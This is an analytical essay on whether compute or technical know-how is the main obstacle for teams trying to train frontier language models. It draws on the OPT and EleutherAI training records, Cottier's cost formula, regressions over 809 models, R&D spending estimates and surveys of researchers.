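Meta published the 114-page logbook its engineers kept of the OPT run. *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022), which includes notes on a talk by Susan Zhang of the OPT team, reports that five engineers had about 1,000 chips for three months. The engineers calculated that the run itself needed 33 days, which left two months for preparation. Cottier's count of 11 people also includes those who evaluated the model.

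The engineers spent the first month on about ten false starts. They began with settings from another project in their lab, changed several of them, often changed them back, and moved towards the settings in the GPT-3 paper. A bug in the code that splits the model across chips wasted some of these runs. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a chapter of course notes that draws on the logbook, adds that trial runs on a smaller model exposed serious problems in the dataset before the month-long run began. The engineers hoped the eleventh attempt would be the real one, but it went badly enough that they dropped it and started a twelfth.

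The OPT model was trained from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, and engineers spent large parts of each day watching the training curves. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts and probably more than 70 automatic ones, and the team replaced over 100 machines.

The loss also diverged repeatedly. The engineers would go back to an earlier saved state, lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and resume training. They noticed that divergence coincided with a sudden collapse in the scaling factor that stops very small numbers from rounding to zero, and with a jump in the size of the values in the model's last layer. They learned to choose a saved state where both looked healthy. They also tried switching to a simpler optimiser in the middle of the run, but progress stalled and they switched back.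 Zhang said that the team had no formal process for its experiments and settled most decisions by debate.

*OPT-175B*, a page of technical notes on the run, estimates that the chips were doing lasting work only 52 to 59% of the time. According to the logbook, idle machines cost $2,500 an hour. If the 30 or so unproductive days all cost that much, they came to about $1.8 million, nearly as much as the productive ones. So a lack of know-how, together with bad hardware, roughly doubled the cost of the final run, but the team still finished within its three months. This fits Dennis's description of tacit knowledge as something that slows a programme without stopping it.

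Much of what the engineers lacked was explicit knowledge. They used a 16-bit number format prone to the rounding trouble described above, and Zhang called it an oversight that they hadn't used bfloat16, which has a wider range. Being told to use bfloat16 could have spared them some of the trouble, although nobody reran the project to check. Picking a restart point is closer to tacit skill, but the engineers still wrote down the signs they looked for.

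Other teams could then learn from the logbook. By early 2024 *ML Engineering* (2024), an online handbook, listed several more logbooks, including those of BLOOM, a large model that Hugging Face helped to organise, and GLM-130B from Tsinghua University. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) now teaches language-model training to supercomputing staff who may never have done it. The course covers saved states, automatic restarts and shared storage, which five engineers had to learn about through experience in 2021. A newcomer can now hear about them in an afternoon, along with advice from the laboratory's own runs.

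### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters

EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, also set out to replicate GPT-3. It got as far as GPT-NeoX-20B, a model about a ninth the size, which it released in February 2022. CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that had moved into cloud computing, lent it the chips. VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3* reports that CoreWeave wanted an open model its customers could use, and that neither paid the other. EleutherAI (2022) blames a year of delays on the chip shortage, technical trouble and "aggressively boring debugging", and notes that its members did the work in their free time.

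The main reason it went no further was a lack of chips. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) report in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that they had 96 chips, each of which sustained 117 trillion operations per second. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, which would have taken 96 chips nearly eleven months at that speed, even without interruptions. Meta had ten times as many chips and got 147 trillion operations per second from each, so the volunteers got about 80% as much out of each chip as Meta's engineers did.

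The shortage also limited what the group could learn. It couldn't search for the best learning rate, so it chose a value between two that OpenAI had published for larger and smaller models. It kept duplicate documents in its training data, partly because it couldn't test at full scale whether removing them would help. The engineers also found a mistake in their code too late to restart, though small experiments later suggested that it had done no harm. The finished model averaged 49.3% on seven standard language tests, compared with 54.0% for the largest GPT-3 model.

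Stella Biderman, one of the project's leaders, told Cottier that the volunteers had already trained several smaller models and had spent a lot of time talking to researchers at the leading labs. She also thought the volunteers had probably been a bit lucky.

Then a new piece of explicit knowledge greatly reduced the compute needed. In March 2022 DeepMind's "Chinchilla" paper showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier calculates that a model with only 15 billion parameters could match GPT-3 with a third of the compute if it trained on 1.17 trillion tokens. EleutherAI's 96 chips could have done that in about three and a half months. The group had come close to the same discovery. Its model kept improving past the point where the engineers had expected to stop, so they let it run to 400 billion tokens, close to the ratio of tokens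 to parameters that DeepMind would recommend. EleutherAI says that this happened "completely by happenstance".

EleutherAI lacked compute, but it would have needed much less if it had known what DeepMind knew. Rankings of compute and know-how as obstacles, including Cottier's, depend on what was public at the time.

### Cottier's trade-off between skill and money

Cottier also worked out how far money can stand in for skill. His formula gives the size of the final run that a team can afford:

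Affordable FLOP = (budget ÷ rental price per FLOP) × U ÷ (K × D)

U is hardware utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the team gets. K is the project's total compute divided by the compute in the final run, so a team that uses no compute on experiments has a K of 1. D is the price the team pays as a share of the normal rental price. A skilled team has a high U, because its code keeps the chips busy, and a low K, because it needs few trials. Cottier assumes that D is 0.3 for a team with its own cluster and 0.63 for one that rents for a year.

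At the time, renting a suitable chip cost about $0.0026 for every 10¹⁵ operations at full speed. A budget of $1 million therefore bought 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP before any waste, only slightly more than GPT-3 needed. The last factor, U ÷ (K × D), had to be at least 0.82. With $10 million it had to be only 0.082. Cottier gives a combination that works for each budget:

| Budget | U | K | D | U ÷ (K × D) | Affordable FLOP |
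|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1M | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.83 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| $10M | 0.3 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.095 | 3.7 × 10²³ |

He thought only top labs could manage the first row. Google was the only developer he knew of that had reached a utilisation of 0.5, and a K of 2 means knowing almost exactly how to train the model before starting. For the second row, he thought four people would be enough if they had two years of full-time experience between them with models of at least a billion parameters. The budget at which only the top three to seven labs could succeed is a rough judgement. The summary of his study puts it at about $2 million instead of $1 million, with an interval from $0.5 million to $5 million.

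The two rows differ by a factor of almost nine. A factor of about two comes from D, which depends on owning a cluster and little on skill. The remaining factor of about four comes from lower skill. A complete beginner might do worse. According to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, experiments can take ten times as much compute as the final run. If K is about 10 and the other values stay as in the second row, the budget is $17 million.

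These are small sums for a rich company. If the formula is right, the food-delivery firm could have reproduced GPT-3 in 2022 with four moderately experienced people by spending more. The same penalty would matter much more at the frontier, because the firm would have to spend four times as much as a leading project to match it.

The formula probably understates the importance of know-how. It treats a lack of skill as a source of waste, and has no term for the chance that a project fails or takes too long. It also assumes that every team needs the same number of operations to match GPT-3, but a team with badly chosen data needs more, and one that had read the Chinchilla paper needed a third as many. Cottier says that utilisation doesn't rise with experience as simply as his model implies. EleutherAI, for example, reached a utilisation of about 0.38 and spent only a third of its compute on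 preparation, which is a better K than Cottier assumed for the top labs.

### Copying from a rough description

The teams that tried to copy GPT-3 had a paper to work from, but other teams have started with much less. In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, far outperformed every rival in CASP14, the field's main competition. At first outsiders knew only the broad outline of its design, and not the specific architecture, exactly what the system was trained to minimise, or the training tricks.

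A small academic team nevertheless built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, in seven months and published it in July 2021, on the same day as DeepMind's full paper. Epoch AI estimates from a chart that RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of how closely predicted shapes matched real ones, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. The academics used 64 chips for four weeks, perhaps half as much compute as DeepMind. AlphaFold 2 itself took about a hundredth as much compute as GPT-3, so a university could afford to compete, and know-how mattered more than it does for large language models. The outline was enough for the academics to get within about ten points of AlphaFold 2. The gap was probably due partly to details they didn't have, but using less compute may also have contributed.

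Labs copied o1 faster and with much larger models. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, but it did not explain how. Other labs had to work out which tasks and rewards to use and how to keep the training stable. Several had their own reasoning models within months. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and described its method in a paper. Epoch AI puts R1's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. Epoch AI also reports hearsay, which it finds believable, that Anthropic had a working version about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

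OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true lag was longer than the gap between these dates. The labs that followed were also experienced and already had strong models they could apply the new method to. For teams like that, learning that the method worked may have been enough. The o1 case is much weaker evidence about a company that has never trained a model.

DeepSeek also showed with R1 how much a developer can copy without any recipe, by training on a stronger model's answers. It trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples from R1, roughly 4 billion tokens. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, scored 94.3% on the MATH benchmark, close to R1's 97.3%. It was further behind on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scoring 62.1% to R1's 71.5%. Epoch AI's best guess is that this kind of copying cuts the compute a follower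 needs severalfold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold, and that the follower still needs its own reinforcement learning.

### What the open recipes leave out

Since 2025 developers have published far more than OpenAI did in 2020. Ai2's recipe for Olmo 3 is among the most complete. Interconnects' *New Talk*, a lecture by Nathan Lambert, covers every stage of building the model's reasoning version. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, runs its experiments in public, including those that fail. Imbue, an AI start-up, has also described how it set up the 511 machines and the network on which it trained a 70-billion-parameter model.

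Before Ai2 wrote its recipe, its own attempt at a 70-billion-parameter model failed in early 2024, members of the team told Interconnects, and they went looking for ways to make training more stable. The OPT, BLOOM and GLM-130B logbooks were already public, which suggests that written accounts of earlier trouble don't fully protect even a skilled team from losing a large run. Less than two years later Ai2 had Olmo 3, which Epoch AI says beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Part of the gain came from training on other models' outputs.

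Even with public recipes, Hugging Face's engineers had to find their own data mixture and track down their own bugs, and the team in *No Second Run* needed three months. Each run used about two-thirds as much compute as GPT-3's. In 2020 it took a leading lab to do a run of that size, and now a small team can do one with public methods and get a far better model. But these runs are still far from the frontier, since DeepSeek's V4 run was about 30 times as large as GPT-3's.

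DeepSeek's technical reports are the closest thing to a public recipe for models of that size, although they omit the data mixture. Moonshot adapted the architecture of DeepSeek's V3 for Kimi K2, which it released about seven months after V3. It had to put together its own data and post-training and find its own way to keep the Muon optimiser stable, a problem Hugging Face's engineers had given up on at 3 billion parameters. Moonshot then published its solution, so later teams don't have to repeat that work.

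### How close to the frontier a recipe can bring a team

A team that follows a recipe starts after the original model is finished, and then has to train its own. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that understood a rival's new methods immediately would need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader moved on. A newcomer also needs time to prepare. OPT and *No Second Run* suggest that a good team can prepare and train a model in about three months at modest scale, and six months seems a reasonable guess for a much larger model.

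Developers who publish full recipes are usually behind the leader. If a lab four months behind publishes its methods and another team takes six months to reproduce the result, that team's model will be about ten months behind the leader. If the lab is seven months behind, the average for Chinese models since 2023, the team's model will be 13 months behind. A team that adds nothing of its own will therefore be close to the one-year limit that defines a frontier-capable team, and a modest delay is enough to put it past that limit.

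The best followers do better than this, so they can't be relying on recipes alone. Moonshot's latest model was 93 days behind, which is hardly longer than a training run. Moonshot must have developed much of its know-how itself, or got it from people and from other models' outputs.

Recipes also help least when a run is larger than any documented one. *GPT-4.5*, a page of notes on how OpenAI trained that model, describes several very large trial runs, followed by a final run that at first performed far below predictions. Engineers improved the final run while it was under way, cutting the estimated time to completion from about two years to something practical. OpenAI had more experience than almost anyone and still met unforeseen problems. Another team working at the same scale later would meet some of the same problems, although it would know that somebody had solved them.

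Even stolen files might not be enough to match a frontier lab. Interviewed in *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), the engineer Shawn Wang argued that a spy who got GPT-4's weights and OpenAI's emails would still lack the "hard-won expertise" of running very large clusters, and that some of this expertise was specific to the data centre Microsoft had built for OpenAI. His co-host Alessio Fanelli added that GPT-4 was already two years old, so the thief would start two years behind. Wang also said that no open model came close to GPT-4 and that the gap was widening. Open developers have since cut their lag to a few months, so the expertise must have been easier to acquire than he feared. But the labs that did this had thousands of chips and years of practice, which a company starting today with only the recipes would not have.

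## Statistical studies and surveys of compute against know-how

Case studies cover only a few teams, which differ in skill, money and timing all at once. Data on many models can help separate these influences. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses data on 809 language models to estimate how much of the difference in their quality comes from training compute and how much from who trained them.

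### The MIT study of 809 models

The models came out between October 2022 and March 2025, and most of the data come from a Hugging Face leaderboard. The researchers, all at MIT, measured a model's quality by its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, corrected for guessing. They used the standard formula to calculate training compute from the numbers of parameters and training tokens.

Scores can't go above 100%, so gains get harder near the top. To allow for this, the researchers converted each score into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the score divided by its shortfall from 100%. A score of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes about 1 and 88% about 2. They then estimated this equation:

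ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score, c is its training compute and β₀ is a constant. The coefficient β is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute, estimated at 0.79. The period effect, δ, is the gain from methods that had spread through the whole field by the time the model came out. The developer effect, ν, or "secret sauce", is the amount by which a developer's models outscore those of small developers with the same compute in the same period. The model effect, ε, is the part of the score that the other terms don't explain.

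The researchers also express each effect as the extra compute that would have produced the same gain:

Compute factor = 10^(effect ÷ β)

Microsoft's developer effect is 1.407, so its factor is 10^(1.407 ÷ 0.789), or about 60. A small developer would have needed about 60 times as much compute to match Microsoft's models. DeepSeek has the smallest factor of the ten major developers, at 2.3. The table shows how factors of different sizes would affect a model that scores 50%.

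| Source of the advantage | Compute factor | Gain in log-odds | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's developer effect | 2.3 | 0.29 | 57% |
| Shared progress from the first period to the last | 7.5 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Efficient against inefficient models from the same developer | 41 | 1.27 | 78% |
| Microsoft's developer effect | 60 | 1.40 | 80% |
| Growth in the top model's training compute | 5,000 | 2.92 | 95% |

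The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers calculate that compute explains 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. These shares depend on the chosen baseline, so the change between the two models is easier to interpret. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and developer effects 0.3. The model effect subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards.

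Know-how mattered much more for small models. The compute major developers needed to score 15% fell 50-fold over the period, with shared progress and developer effects contributing about equally.

The frontier result is less certain than the percentages suggest, because it relies on an estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute that looks too high. OpenAI has not published the figure, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI analysis, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on the final runs of all the models it released around that time. At the chip prices and utilisation rates they assume for two other labs, that sum would buy at most about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenth of the outside estimate. If GPT-4.5 used that much compute, scaling would account for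 about 2.1 of the 2.5 points.

The value of β also varies. Among the larger models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds. At that rate, a 5,000-fold increase accounts for about 1.7 of the 2.5 points. Both corrections together reduce compute's share to about half, although β would change if the GPT-4.5 figure did. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the outside estimates, which made DeepSeek-V3 the top model. Compute was still the largest contributor, but the components they report for that comparison don't add up to the total, so compute's exact share is unclear. Compute seems to have been the largest single cause of progress at the frontier in those years, but these results don't establish that it accounted for nearly all of it.

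The developer effects are least certain for the leading labs. The estimates for DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not statistically distinguishable from zero. OpenAI's factor is about 10, but the standard error is so large that the true value could be anywhere from 0.2 to more than 500. Microsoft's and Nvidia's factors are much more precise, but they mostly concern small models. The study therefore shows that developers differ in skill, but not how much better the leading labs are than the rest.

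The 41-fold spread within single developers is harder to interpret. It is the ratio of efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles, after adjusting for developer and period. Some of the spread must come from models built for other purposes, such as writing code, whose abilities don't fully show up on an exam of general knowledge. But if much of it reflects how well each project went, even a company with plenty of know-how can't be sure of a good result. Ai2's failed 70-billion-parameter run would fit this reading.

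The study also leaves out reasoning models because the researchers had no data on the compute they use while answering. When the researchers added the ten excluded models, they found that frontier progress depended somewhat less on scale. Every leading lab now builds reasoning models, so the results describe an earlier stage of the field.

### Teams and costs missing from the data

Teams that never released a model are missing from the data. Suppose ten companies each buy 50,000 chips, three train good models, and the other seven give up or shelve a bad one. Only the three successes would appear on a leaderboard. Compute might predict their scores very well, but the regression would not show that a lack of know-how had stopped the other seven. The food-delivery firm would enter the data only after it had solved the problem.

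Many of the 809 models are adaptations of other models rather than independent training runs. On the leaderboard, 770 models trace back to 211 base models, and Mertens and colleagues assign each adapted model the compute used to train its base model. A hobbyist who adapts Llama appears in the data as a small developer with Meta's compute. The developer effects therefore partly reflect differences between companies and people who adapted someone else's model. Comparing companies with other teams that trained their own models would be more useful.

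Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another complication. Mertens and colleagues count access to such "teacher models" as part of the secret sauce. A developer that trains on a rival's outputs gets a better score for the same compute, so it looks more skilled, but part of its advantage comes from the compute the rival used to train the teacher. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by larger models, which may help explain its factor of 60.

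Nvidia's Minitron 4B, the smallest model from a major developer to reach the 15% score, shows how large the distortion can be. Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and retraining the smaller one on the original's outputs. Its recorded compute is about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, enough to train a 4-billion-parameter model on roughly 100 billion tokens. That could account for the retraining but not for training the larger model.

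The regression also omits research compute. A lab that runs thousands of experiments will probably find a better training recipe, and its final model will then look efficient for its training compute. That efficiency came from research compute, but the regression counts it as secret sauce. This omission and distillation both make know-how look more important than it is.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because using a very large amount of compute well takes skill. A team that can't keep 16,000 chips working together can't complete a run of that size, and a sensible company won't give such a run to people who haven't managed a smaller one. The developer effect removes the part of a company's skill that stays constant, but if the company gets better at large runs as its runs grow, much of the benefit will count as a return to compute. Nobody has measured these biases, so it isn't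 clear which is larger.

Among developers that could already train or adapt a model and chose to publish it, the study found that more compute was associated with much better models. This finding applies to newcomers only if they meet those conditions.

### Experiments and the source of new methods

Labs spend most of their research and development (R&D) compute on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's roughly $5 billion in R&D compute spending in 2024. For two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), they took total spending from the labs' stock exchange listing documents and estimated the cost of each released model from its FLOP count. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's figure is particularly uncertain because a single model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about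 40% of its final-run spending.

In Cottier's formula, K is a project's total compute divided by the compute in its final run. These figures imply a K of about 10 for OpenAI, 8 for Z.ai and 4 for MiniMax, whereas Cottier assumed 2 for the most skilled labs. OpenAI has the highest K but is obviously not the least skilled of the three. Its total includes compute for basic research, generating training data and experiments for future models, which a team copying one known model could mostly skip. So a high K can mean that a lab is exploring new methods rather than wasting compute.

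Denain and Wu reason that followers should therefore put a larger share of their compute into final runs, since they can learn from the leader what works. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to confirm or reject it. Still, Z.ai's spending suggests that following takes more than running a known recipe.

Training compute has also become a less reliable guide to how much a lab spends on compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, while its R&D compute spending was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A regression on training compute would attribute GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.5 to know-how, although OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop it.

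Much of what labs learn from experiments eventually becomes public. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, and uses the paper that introduced each one to estimate how much compute its development took. The experiments behind the transformer, the network design that nearly all language models share, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight chips. GPT-3's training run took nearly 8,000 times as much. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware, since a method for spreading a model over hundreds of chips has to be tested on hundreds of chips.

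About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and a similar share with eight H100 AI chips, which one well-funded university group could own. This suggests that inventing a useful method often depends more on insight than on compute.

Barnett's figures cover only published experiments. As he acknowledges, they leave out failed experiments, the later work of checking that a method still helps in a large model, and methods that closed labs keep to themselves. For every idea in his list, there were presumably many that looked just as good in a small test but failed at scale. Finding out which ideas work at scale takes a lot of computation, much of which a follower can avoid by reading what Meta and DeepSeek chose to use. The original experiments are also using more computation. Among innovations that needed a significant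 amount, the requirement grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical one will need about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, more than three times GPT-3's training run.

Some of the most valuable methods also work best at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gain in compute efficiency between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, although this rests partly on extrapolation. They were the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, and the rebalancing of model size and training text that DeepMind's Chinchilla paper recommended. Both were public, so the most valuable know-how of those years was not secret. But both gave larger gains in larger models, so a lab with few chips benefits less from knowing about them.

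Across the wider research field, compute and success are only weakly related. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among papers that reported their hardware, having ten times as much computing capacity was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in citation rank. The fifth of papers with the most hardware had 84% to 90% of the total capacity but 27% to 32% of the citations. This supports Barnett's point that good ideas can need little compute. It provides almost no evidence about frontier training, since even in 2025 only about 12% of the papers that gave a chip count had used more than eight chips.

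### Whether compute can replace researchers

How far a rich company can make up for missing researchers by running more experiments depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it for AI research. They wanted to know whether huge numbers of AI researchers could make progress without more chips, but the same number also bears on whether chips can stand in for people. Their model of research effort is:

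Effort = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

K is research compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. Suppose compute and labour have equal weight and a company multiplies its compute by ten without hiring anyone. If σ is 2.58, research effort rises about 4.6-fold. If σ is 0.5, it rises 1.8-fold, and if σ is close to 0 it barely rises, because each experiment needs a fixed amount of a researcher's attention.

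Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from how four labs (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over that time. If labs can easily substitute one for the other, they should have responded by using a lot more compute per researcher:

ln(K ÷ L) = constant + σ ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

This gave an estimate of 2.58, which would mean that the food-delivery firm can make up for a shortage of researchers by buying more compute. But if researchers have to test ideas at close to full size, each experiment needs more compute as frontier models grow. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra chips are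 useless without more people to use them.

The data aren't good enough to show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each lab in each year, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research. Calculating the price of compute differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1, the dividing line between inputs that substitute easily for each other and inputs that mostly have to be used together.

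The figures for research compute are the weakest part. Whitfill and Wu had none for most years, so they assumed, based on one news report about OpenAI, that every lab always spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute. In the first version, the size of this fraction affects only the constant term, but the fraction has to stay the same over time, and OpenAI's spending around GPT-5 suggests that it doesn't. The second version has a worse problem. It controls for training compute while trying to explain a quantity that Whitfill and Wu calculated from training compute, so its very close fit to the data is little evidence that it is right.

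Buying more chips also differs from having more time. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measure research judgement in units of compute, so someone who matches an expert's result with half the experimental compute has twice the expert's "taste". Their tests allow one chip and one experiment at a time. They point out that a longer project gives a researcher more rounds of learning from results, while a bigger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. A newcomer with a year to catch up can buy more chips, but if each round of large experiments takes a month, it gets only twelve rounds, and good judgement matters most when there are few rounds.

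*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that how far compute limits frontier research "is not publicly established". That seems right. The labs could probably answer much of the question from their records of which experiments they ran and who designed them, but they have little reason to publish those records.

### Epoch AI's case that a tenfold gap is too wide

In its essay, Epoch AI considers the gap between the leaders and skilled labs with roughly a tenth of their compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A lab with less compute could try to catch up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or distilling their models. Epoch AI's main point is that a method helps a lab catch up only if it helps that lab more than it helps the leader. If both become three times as efficient, for example,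 the tenfold gap remains.

Leading labs probably have an advantage in inventing new methods, because they can run more experiments and pay researchers more, and because some methods work better at scale. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. A shortage of chips does push poorer labs to find ways to use less compute, and DeepSeek has found several, but its rivals can learn them from its papers.

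Copying works in both directions for the same reason. Researchers also move both ways between poorer and richer labs. For scale, the essay cites an estimate from the economics of innovation that a company's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms in similar technologies raise their R&D by 10%. The essay acknowledges that this is not directly comparable, but the effect doesn't look large enough to replace nine-tenths of a lab's compute.

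Distillation, by contrast, clearly helps the follower more. MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens from conversations with Anthropic's Claude, about 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. But Epoch AI expects only a severalfold saving, which would not close a tenfold gap. A distilled model can also do well on the benchmarks that its developer had in mind and worse on others, especially tests of factual recall. Leaders could also prevent distillation by keeping their best models for themselves or for selected customers.

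The argument is convincing about who can lead, but a follower can be a year late, and in a year the whole field learns to use compute more efficiently. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. The 7.5-fold shared progress that Mertens and colleagues measured over roughly 20 months implies a similar annual rate, although nearly all of it came in the first half of that period. If distillation cuts the compute needed by another factor of three, a lab could match last year's leader with about a ninth of the compute the leader used. The calculation is rough and the two reductions may overlap, but it suggests that a tenfold compute gap could keep a skilled lab out of first place and still leave it frontier-capable, which fits the record of the Chinese labs.

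By the same calculation, a team using methods a year out of date needs about three times as much compute to get the same result, which a very rich company could afford. But the estimate applies to teams that had learned last year's methods properly, and there is no similar figure for a team that has only read about them. Compute budgets are also growing quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, so even a tenth of a leader's compute is now a very large purchase.

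### Surveys of researchers

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University ran the best-known survey on this question in 2022, mostly in June, several months before ChatGPT came out. CSET wanted to know whether compute was the main constraint on AI research, as many American policymakers believed. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, describe compiling a list of about 27,000 authors at American institutions who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and adding nearly 4,000 people in technical AI jobs in industry. They received 410 complete responses, 67% from academics and 29% from people in industry.

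Asked about their most significant recent project, 90% of respondents rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for "large amounts of compute". If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. They also said they rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of people or data than for lack of compute. CSET concluded that governments could not treat compute as an all-purpose way to influence AI progress.

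The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two options are worded differently. Nearly every research project needs skill, but only some need a large amount of compute. An input can also be important without being scarce. The question about a doubled budget is more informative, because respondents said what they would buy next.

The larger problem is that the survey's typical respondent was an academic working on something like computer vision or robotics, for whom a few chips might be enough. Respondents who used a lot of compute worried more about getting enough, and academics with the heaviest use worried most. Gelles and colleagues say that compute does constrain work on large general models, and that this affects a small minority of researchers. The number of teams that can train frontier models depends on that minority.

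The respondents' forecasts have not held up very well so far. While 59% strongly agreed that more compute had driven progress over the previous decade, only 40% expected it to do so over the next, and they expected better algorithms to matter more. In the three years after the survey, frontier training compute grew enormously and was the largest source of improvement in the MIT data.

Academics have since fallen much further behind. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four chips at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. It also reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that Epoch AI identified none from academia. Universities may face other barriers to frontier training, but compute is now an obvious one.

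Interviews with people at the leading labs are more relevant, though the samples are tiny. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, who considered a scenario in which AI systems gave their company 900 times as much research labour. Most thought the time and compute needed for experiments would then be the main bottleneck, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. The scenario assumed abundant labour, so these answers don't show that labour was plentiful at the time. The interviewees guessed that progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster, which implies that more skilled labour would be very valuable even without extra chips. One thought fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, was limited more by talent than by compute.

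Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 current or former employees of frontier companies. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in five. The interviews again concerned what might hold back automated research, not what holds back companies today. But one researcher at a frontier company called human time "a very key constraint on progress". Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what research was worth doing, and many of them expected the deciding to be harder to automate.

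People at leading labs work among experienced colleagues, so they notice a shortage of chips more than a shortage of know-how. An engineer at the food-delivery firm might say that know-how is the bigger constraint. None of these surveys sought out companies that had bought the chips, tried to train a large model and given up, though these companies could best say whether a lack of know-how had stopped them.

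## Small teams that succeeded and well-funded teams that fell short

Companies that trained a strong model with few people and chips, or a mediocre one with plenty of both, can show what surveys miss. The best-documented small team is DeepSeek, which the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer founded in 2023. After DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% as investors wondered whether frontier AI needed so many chips.

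### Who built DeepSeek's models

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five major papers. They found profiles for 211 of them in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research publications. Each profile lists the institutions that the person has given on published papers, so it shows roughly where they have worked and studied. Thirty-one people were on all five papers. A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution added the papers on V3.2 and V4, which brought the total to 356 authors. In the update, 31 people were again on every paper. They should be the same 31, because anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five.

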